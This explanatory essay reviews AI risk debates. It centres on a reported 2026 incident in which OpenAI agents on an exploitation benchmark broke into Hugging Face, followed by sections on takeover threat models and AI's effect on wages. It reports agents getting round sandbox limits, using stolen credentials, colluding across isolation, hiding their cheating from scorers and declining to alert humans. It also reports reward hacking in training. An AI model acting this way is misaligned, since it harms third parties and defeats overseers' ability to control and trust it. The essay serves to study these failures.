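OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in includes examples from OpenAI's own training. In one, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward, which made it more likely to do something similar again.

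Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page had no setting for it. The agent gave itself full control of the computer to change the time, and it was also rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to get around the test computers' limits both became more common during the training that led to the break-in.

OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. But reward hacks are hard to distinguish from legitimate solutions, because customers often want clever shortcuts. Looking up an answer on a public website might be good research in one task and cheating in another.

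### What were the Hugging Face agents after?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to get a hidden code, and it was told that using any other method would count as failing.

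Many of the 898 tasks were impossible, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. The agents that later cooperated were mostly working on those 198. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines roughly 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed a scorer would check how they obtained each code. The agents wanted to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it, and they thought Hugging Face might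 have useful information.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding answers or other agents' attempts. About 60 were mainly motivated by learning about the scorer, and about 30 by finding answers or attempts. A few wanted to help the other agents, and some hoped to find something useful.

The agents understood what OpenAI wanted but misjudged how it would score them. OpenAI was not checking how they got the codes, so the agents could have passed by handing the codes in.

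### What did they know?

In records that investigators read in August, agents often wrote that they were doing something their instructions did not allow. The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating.

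A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's computers because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details. When an agent asked the others whether it should email a researcher for access to data, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. But more than 90% of the agents exchanging messages during the attack joined in. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. Some said reporting wasn't their task, or that they saw no way to do it.

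The agents also tried hard to hide their cheating, mostly from the automatic scorer and security checks. The investigators found little sign that the agents meant to deceive people.

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on the investigation and could not read most of the material themselves. They relied on AI agents to sort it, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found errors in the agents' work and expect there are more. They had no time to check the figures on motives closely, and their sample for what the attacking agents knew was only 10 to 30 records. But quotations from several attacking agents support the main finding, that agents recognised the attack as unwanted and joined it anyway.

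Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who lectures at Stanford, thinks the public has misread the incident. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, he called it a total failure of the test environment and blamed OpenAI for designing the test badly. OpenAI had switched off its safety controls, which he compared to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. He also objected to describing the agents as a thousand separate minds, since they were copies of the same program working on different problems.

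Kaplan is right that 700 agents joining is not like 700 people each deciding to commit a crime. Nearly all the agents ran on one experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, so their choices mostly reflect how that model tends to behave. But the failure of the test environment explains only why the agents could get out, not why they carried on after writing that they shouldn't. Testing a model without outside controls is also the best way to learn whether it would restrain itself.

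One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get. OpenAI described it as an outlier that depended on a combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents.

OpenAI also has evidence that the setting matters. It built a new test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task, and ran it with the software and instructions that customers get. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In early experiments, this setup could make attacks more than 100 times rarer. Because OpenAI changed the software as well as the instructions, the result doesn't show how much a plain instruction does by itself. Still, it suggests that a model may break rules in one setting and mostly keep them in another, despite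 having the same knowledge of what people want.

### How close is this to the paperclip story?

The agents' goal, passing a test, was as ordinary as making paperclips. They took login details and used other people's computers because these might help, and 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in gaining such resources. According to Fortune, OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent. This fits the claim that an AI with a harmless goal could harm people because their property is useful to it.

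OpenAI had clearly told the agents which method to use, and they understood the instruction. The trouble seems to have come from training, which had rewarded some agents for passing by any means that worked. The incident therefore supports Pinker's claim that capable systems will understand a request, but it counts against the idea that they will then act on it.

The agents also behaved unlike a paperclip maximiser. Some spoiled their own chances of passing so that others could learn something, and a few gave up an option because they thought it was wrong. Most of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. When Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, some noticed that they had lost access and decided to wait. A machine that valued only paperclips would have no reason to help others or hold back in these ways, and it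 would resist any shutdown it saw coming.

### Do good and bad behaviour spread?

A more hopeful possibility is that training a model to behave well in one area makes it behave well in others. The first evidence was of the opposite effect. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that language models trained to write flawed computer code also declared themselves to be Nazis and behaved badly in other ways unrelated to code. If bad traits spread like this, good ones might too. Training Claude to give advice about other people's dilemmas improved its own conduct, which fits this idea.

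In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the result as mildly good news for fairly weak AI but think it matters little for superintelligence. They doubt that what a model has learned as "goodness" matches actual goodness. For example, it might give too much weight to what most people approve of and too little to uncomfortable truths. Yudkowsky's "Value Is Fragile" explains why they think such small errors could be disastrous.

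They also doubt that a model's concept of goodness would reliably drive its behavior, since a little training can make it profess virtue or, if the training is different, vice. They compare the model to an actor with many masks, and say that what matters is the machinery that chooses the mask.

Gemini's sabotage illustrates the first objection, since a model can act on a moral concern in a way its makers would call a betrayal. Kutasov and colleagues partly answer the second. They found that improvements in Claude's behaviour survived later reinforcement learning, so at least some of them were not superficial. But nobody has shown that the improvements would survive a large increase in ability, which is the change Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

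### Does reinforcement learning make models seek power?

Reinforcement learning could plausibly encourage unwanted behavior because it trains a model to achieve results. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have released copies saved at different points in training. They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks, which invite a model to reason about actions such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself, breaking into computers or deceiving people. A second AI model judged whether each answer contained such reasoning.

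| Point in training | Answers showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, after copying example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| Late in reinforcement learning (step 1,375) | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

In a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% before these later stages to 22.4% at the end, so reinforcement learning did not steadily push either model towards power-seeking. The early peak is less certain than the later fall, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version.

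The researchers suggest that the kind of reward matters. OLMo-3 earned rewards when a program confirmed its answers were correct, in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where gathering resources or deceiving people would rarely help. OpenAI's agents had computers they could explore and sometimes impossible tasks, and they could earn rewards by getting round the rules. This may be why bad behaviour fell in OLMo-3 and rose in OpenAI's agents. However, the two studies also used different models and measured different things, and OLMo-3 only wrote answers while OpenAI's agents took actions. Alparslan and colleagues also warn that the final model might have kept the same tendencies and become less likely to put them into words.

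None of these models could have overpowered humanity, so none has had to choose whether to do so. An AI that would seize control only if it were almost certain to succeed might behave perfectly in every test developers can run today, because it could not yet succeed. Good behavior is therefore stronger evidence about systems at today's level of ability than about a superintelligence.

It is also hard to predict from current systems' misconduct how more capable ones will behave. A more capable agent might have realised that OpenAI wasn't checking how it got the codes, handed them in and left Hugging Face alone, though it would still have cheated. Developers may also correct faults like these before they build anything far more powerful, as Anthropic seems to have done with blackmail. But they have to find the faults while the systems are still weak enough to correct, and that is harder when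 a model hides its cheating from an automatic scorer.

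## Could a superintelligent AI overpower humanity?

Developers can correct a faulty AI as long as they can retrain it or switch it off. People who fear a takeover assume that a superintelligence could prevent its developers from doing either, and could then defeat anyone else who tried to stop it. Besides intelligence, it would need money, computers, machines and usually help from people, and it would start with only what its developers give it.

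The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning alone over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did some of this for a few days, but the company could still lock them out.

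### One system far ahead, or many in charge

An AI might gain enough power through Good's intelligence explosion, a loop in which each AI speeds up the research that produces the next, until one system is far ahead of every person and every rival. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that such a loop would begin within two to ten years. The loop would run inside an AI company, where regulation is light and the staff are expert users of AI, so it would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

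Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build, and each new generation doubles the speed of research. The time between generations shrinks if each one takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and grows if each takes three times as much:

| Work needed for each new generation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
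|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 3 times the last | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In theory, the 1.5 case fits infinitely many generations into four years. That is physically impossible, so something would stop it, and a shortage of computers might do so early. If running experiments on chips takes up a quarter of all research time and AI makes everything else instant, research goes at most four times as fast unless the company buys more chips or learns to manage with fewer experiments.

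An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible because virtually every real process eventually stops improving. Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually but sees no good argument that it will do so just before AI reaches human level. Aircraft speeds, for example, levelled off long ago, but far above the speed of a human runner.

AI systems could overpower humanity without any one of them being far ahead of the others, if many of them already run the things people depend on. In Carlsmith's version of this worry, companies and governments put AI in charge of payments, deliveries, power grids and weapons because it saves money or because their rivals are doing it. The systems then have access that a lone AI would have to gain for itself. In one scenario from RAND, an American research organisation, an AI controls robots and drones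 as well as water and power supplies.

Many systems with different goals might hold one another back, but copies of the same model tend to share the same faults, as the agents at Hugging Face did. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that efforts to contain an AI may fail if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They also found no consensus on the best warning signs.

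### How much AI research does AI do?

In September 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the field was nowhere close to AI that could keep improving itself. AI has since taken on much more of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

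OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

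If an intelligence explosion had begun, AI progress should be accelerating. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that progress sped up by about 90% in 2024, but the pace has since stayed fairly steady at around 15 points a year. This is evidence against an explosion so far, but it covers only released models, and most of the research that Claude led in August will affect later ones.

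METR's measurements look more dramatic. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The figure rose from around three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. METR considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't show whether the pace has changed since.

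### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker objects to the idea of a scale of intelligence that runs from animals through dull and clever people to superintelligence. In his letter to Alexander, he argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The essay in Persuasion makes a similar point using the psychologist Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences, which separates linguistic, spatial, musical and other abilities. It adds that passing the bar exam does not make a machine a competent lawyer.

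Psychologists find that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and they call the common factor g. In an email discussion with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania suggested that debates about g may have primed people to think of intelligence as something real on a single scale that includes animals and machines.

Alexander defends the scale. He cites studies that found something like g in rats, primates and birds, and says that across species g may be as simple as the number of neurons. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks that test skills as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

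Alexander also thinks words like "bigger" and "smarter" are vague in close cases but perfectly clear in extreme ones. He retells a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that no machine could be larger than a person because size is not a single quantity. A snake, for example, is longer than a person but thinner. A cruise ship, however, is plainly bigger than a person.

His third point concerns Pinker's record. In 2022 GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that such failures would persist in larger models. GPT-4 could do the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker wrote that he doubted AI would improve exponentially.

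Alexander has the better argument that it makes sense to call one system generally smarter than another. But we can't infer from the finding of one common factor how far the scale goes or how much power a high score brings. AI's abilities are also still uneven. Alexander expects AI to surpass people eventually even at its weakest skills if it keeps improving. Until then, a plan that needs several abilities can fail for lack of one, so an AI's weakest necessary skill may matter more than its average.

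### Does more intelligence keep paying off?

Hanania has argued that each extra bit of intelligence helps less than the one before. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, because a bright eight-year-old can learn to play it perfectly, and even a superintelligence could then only draw with her. In chess, however, extra skill kept winning games long after programs had surpassed the best human players. How much superintelligence would help an AI gain power depends on which of the problems involved are more like noughts and crosses than chess.

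Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast elections and wars much better than trained teams of people with simple software, because these events depend partly on chance and on facts nobody has. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The prediction about persuasion already looks shakier. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But giving to a good cause is very different from helping an AI take control of your country, and nobody has tested whether AI could persuade people to do that.

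Small advantages can also add up. Someone who makes 10,000 separate one-dollar bets at even odds, with a 51% chance of winning each, will end up $200 ahead on average and has about a 98% chance of making money. A slightly better forecaster could get rich this way by making thousands of investments. But a takeover attempt that people would notice is more like a single bet, where a 1% advantage helps little.

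The need for observation and experiment, which Pinker points out, is a different kind of limit. However clever an AI is, it cannot work out from first principles how a new drug affects the liver. The AI Futures Project answers that a better learner needs less evidence. It notes that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took two decades, so machines could learn much faster than they do now. It also sees no reason to think people learn as fast as any learner could. A better learner would need fewer experiments, but each one would take just as long. If a side effect takes five years to appear, the AI has to wait five years to see it or risk being wrong.

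### Slow institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Before a new capability can change much, someone has to build a product around it, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the cost. An AI cannot remove these limits by improving its own design. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan also points to a big gap between AI models and products, because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

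They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, under 1% of its users used them on any given day. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Estimates of adoption depend heavily on what counts as use.

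Slow adoption would give people time to notice and correct problems if the danger came from many systems gradually taking over important work. It would protect much less against an AI that becomes more capable than other systems while still inside a company, then escapes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They mean people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI acting on its own, like the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

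Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are wrong, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

### What extinction would take

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to test whether AI could cause human extinction. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They did not count a global catastrophe with survivors. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

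They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear war would probably leave survivors but that the team could not rule out extinction by the other two. Any such attempt would be immensely difficult. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met all four of these conditions:

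- It has the aim of causing extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep going without people to support it.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps without intending to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and the catastrophe is very uncertain.

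The condition about aims fits the question RAND asked, but not the paperclip story, in which people die as a side effect. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios concern deliberate attempts to kill everyone, not what an AI might do with the land and air once nobody could stop it.

### Who would keep the power on?

RAND's last condition is a serious obstacle for any AI trying to operate without people. Data centres need electricity and cooling, chips wear out, and making new ones takes mines, factories and thousands of specialists. An AI that killed these people would soon stop running. To survive, it would have to keep them alive at least until robots could replace them.

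A hostile AI may not have to wait long for robots it could control. The AI Futures Project accepts that building robots and refitting factories would be slower than adopting software, but expects AI to help overcome the obstacles. RAND has warned that if robots become common, a single software update could put millions of them under a hostile AI's control.

Until then, people have some power over AI because it needs their work. They can use that power only if enough of them refuse to work at the same time, know what they are refusing, and can bear the consequences. By then, hospitals and water companies might need the AI as much as it needs them, so switching it off could also be very dangerous. An AI that depends on people has a good reason not to exterminate them but no strong reason to obey them, just as a dictator depends on farmers and electricians without obeying them.

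### Control takes less than extinction

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, argues that RAND set the wrong threshold, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. It killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the country then surrendered. An AI that had gained control would have no deadline, and could cause extinction later by any means.

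Three of RAND's four conditions for human extinction matter less for control. An AI seeking control would not need to want anyone dead or have the means to kill everyone, and it could let people keep running the power stations. It would still need to persuade or deceive many people and avoid discovery until it was hard to remove.

The Dutch example also shows how much an occupier needs. Germany had an army in the country and relied on Dutch officials who kept doing their jobs. The occupation still ended after five years because other countries were fighting Germany. An AI would have to get people or robots to do what soldiers do, and it would have to leave no one outside its control who was strong enough to drive it out.

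## Would people still earn a living beside machines that do everything better?

Even if no AI ever overpowers anyone, people could lose their income because machines do nearly all work more cheaply. Economists often respond with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed in the nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. A country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at making everything, and the same may be true of people who trade with machines.

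### How both sides gain

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, and a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. The machine is far better at both. But it gives up 2 reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. Because the person gives up less to make a meal, they have a comparative advantage in cooking.

Now suppose they trade at one report per meal. A person who wants reports can spend an hour cooking two meals and swap them for two reports, instead of writing one. The machine's owner gives up two reports for those meals, instead of the four the machine could have written in the time it would take to cook them. Any rate between half a report and two reports per meal leaves both sides better off.

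The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because every hour he spent typing would be an hour away from his deals.

A company can run many copies of an AI, so an AI's time is not scarce the way a person's is. Smith thinks computing power will be the scarce resource. In his example, a unit of computing power could provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor could provide an appointment worth $200. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn at something else, which Smith assumes is much less than $200.

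He argues that more AI would not change this. It would make society richer, and richer people would want more of what AI does best, so using AI for anything else would become more expensive. In a rich enough society, people might happily pay a human doctor $2,000 for an appointment.

Many readers thought Smith was promising everyone a good job. When he reran the essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026, he explained that he had said only that this was possible, provided that something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. He now favours laws to stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need.

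### Why the wage could still be tiny

Comparative advantage shows that people do better by trading with machines than by refusing to, but not that they will earn enough to live on. The price of machine work limits wages, so if a machine does an hour of human work for c dollars, a person can earn at most c dollars for that hour.

In the example, a person needs an hour to cook what the machine cooks in a twenty-fifth of an hour. The most a person can earn therefore depends on the price of machine time:

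| Price of a machine hour | Machine's price for cooking a meal | Most a human cook can earn per hour | Most a human report writer can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | $20 | $5 |
| $5 | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.05 |

Cooking pays people four times as much as writing reports in both rows, so their comparative advantage has not changed. But many people could live on $20 an hour, while someone earning 20 cents an hour makes $2 in a ten-hour day.

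Low pay matters less if prices fall too. When machine time costs $5 an hour, 20 cents still buys enough of it to cook two meals. But producing food also takes land and energy, which machines may not make cheaper. If the ingredients for a meal cost $3, a person earning 20 cents an hour has to work 15 hours to buy them.

Smith's argument therefore depends on machine time staying expensive. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his essay, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough. One questionable assumption is that the supply of machines stays limited. If a machine hour costs $5 to provide and sells for $500, companies have a reason to keep building machines until the price falls close to $5. Smith answers that computing power is very hard to add, and notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

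Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives some support to each side. It estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. The world has billions of workers, so the best AI will still be scarce for a while. But Epoch also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a wage ceiling of $20 an hour would fall to 20 cents in less than two years. The cost estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, so it doesn't show how fast the price of a robot cook will fall.

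### As machines approach the last human task

Economists have also modeled how wages would change on the way to full automation. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can, a lower bar than superintelligence. They divide all work into small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine would need to do them. In their model, machines take over harder tasks as computing improves.

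The tasks depend on one another, as cooking and washing up do in a restaurant. When machines take over some of them, the economy produces more, and the remaining human work becomes more valuable. But workers crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. Investment in more machines helps workers because it increases demand for the work that only people can do. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

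In the model, workers lose their advantage over machines when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

where K is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the amount of labour. If the two are equal, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at 10/11, or about 91%. In one simulation of that second case, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%. Rising wages are therefore no guarantee that wages won't collapse later.

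Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
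| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some hard tasks always remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the starting values they chose, wages after a collapse settle at a little over a third of their original level, so a worker on $30 an hour would end up on about $11. This would be a disaster for many families, but it is far more than 20 cents an hour. In the two AGI scenarios, wages then stay at that level while the economy grows by 18% a year.

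The simulations leave out several things that could change the result. If AI also speeds up research, wages rise along with everything else. If people insist on human judges and priests, and there are enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything. But if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, workers do worse. When Korinek and Suh gave such a resource a 10% share of income, wages peaked after about ten years even under business as usual.

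### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo looks at what happens in the long run if machines can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

Restrepo explains why people and machines would not each stick to what they do relatively best. Suppose people did all the cooking and machines did everything else, including writing reports. The supply of reports would keep growing but the supply of meals would not, so meals would become more expensive until it paid to have machines cook as well. He compares this to trade between a huge country and a tiny one, where the huge country makes both goods and its costs set the prices.

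In the example, a meal would then trade for two reports, the best rate a human cook could get. But the cook's wage would still fall as the price of machine time fell.

In his model, wages for work that machines also do settle at

wage = A × CEU

where A is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce, and CEU is the amount of computing needed to replace the worker at the task where that takes the most. This is why the person in the example cooks, since cooking saves four times as much machine time as writing reports.

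Some work might stay entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, from work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. Machines eventually take over the first kind, but companies might have better uses for their computers than doing the second. People who do the second kind would still earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise companies would replace them.

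As computing power grows, the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. But Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI and work as people used to. The economy would then produce more in total, which is impossible if competitive markets already make the best use of everyone.

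This argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland, it has to compete with the AI economy for the land. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and he points out that people own the land and would collect the rent.

In *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, researchers at MIT and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reply that the gains to workers are much less certain. They point out that rare earth minerals could limit growth however capable AI becomes. They also note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's workers already benefit from partial automation.

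In Korinek and Suh's model, workers earn the same after full automation as they would with no automation. Restrepo's guarantee could therefore hold while most people lost much of what they earn today.

Restrepo also considers how suddenly wages might change. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, workers have time to move to other tasks and their pay changes gradually. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, while those whose work is still hard to automate earn a large premium.

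### Competing for land and energy

The most pessimistic of these forecasts comes from Matthew Barnett, who also argued that GPT-4 had made it easier to specify human values. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for what an economy produces:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. The exponents show how much each input matters. Barnett treats AIs that can do any job as extra labour.

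Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AIs make the workforce 100 times larger and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 84%. If investment also makes capital 100 times larger, they fall by only 37%, because land is now the only input that hasn't grown. Technology would have to become about 1.6 times as productive to make up for that.

Barnett thinks that because AIs can do research too, technology may well keep up with their growing numbers for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each extra AI competes for the same land and energy, and wages fall.

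Before the Industrial Revolution, similar pressure kept most people close to subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because deaths made workers scarcer. AIs would remove this floor. If an AI can do a person's work on less energy than the person needs, employers can keep hiring AIs at a wage that would starve a human. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He did not derive these estimates from the formula.

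Smith accepts that people could be outbid for energy. He mentions the late nineteenth-century famine that killed millions in India, which growing crops for sale may have made worse. He is more optimistic than Barnett because he expects chips to run short before energy does and governments to step in if people are about to starve. He and Barnett therefore disagree mostly about what limits the number of AIs and what governments would do, and much less about comparative advantage.

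### What happened to horses

Horses show that a worker can keep a comparative advantage and still disappear from the economy. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to a history quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. There was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed". The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958.

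Horses were still better at pulling carts than at anything else they could do. But stables took up valuable city land and horses took a lot of human time, and their owners found more profitable uses for both. Smith says food was a smaller problem, since it was getting cheaper.

The number of American horses later recovered to about ten million, according to Kilby (2007), *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* gives a more recent estimate of 6.7 million. People now keep horses largely for pleasure. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about jobs in entertainment, sport and companionship, where customers may want a human. Such jobs will probably survive, but nothing in economics ensures there will be enough of them or that they will pay well.

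How many jobs survive depends partly on whether a machine can ever replace the human part of the work. Thompson and colleagues argue that machines can't replace athletes, because people watch sport to see human struggle and achievement. Restrepo doubts that this applies to most work. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI were as good as the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour.

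The comparison with horses also fails because people have legal rights. Horses could not own property, save money or vote to tax the motor cars that replaced them, and when their work lost value, their owners decided what happened to them. People without work could live on savings, pensions or public support.

### Who owns the machines?

If wages collapse while the economy grows, most income goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners receive 40. Machines then raise output to 1,000, but total wages fall to 20 and owners receive 980. Someone who lives entirely on wages loses two-thirds of their income, while the income of someone who owns a thousandth of the capital and does no work rises from 0.04 to 0.98.

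A 5% tax on the owners' income would raise 49, more than the 40 that workers lost. In an economy this rich, wages would matter much less than who owns property and what the tax rules are. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation will probably make most people much better off even if wages fall below subsistence, because people also have income from investments and other sources. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their argument is sound for people who own investments, but those who own little would depend on public support or charity.

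Barnett himself mentions in his essay that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Smith worries that AI systems might eventually demand to own their means of production, and then profits would no longer go to people. People also need enough political influence to get government support, and that influence may be harder to have when nobody needs their work.

### What employment figures show so far

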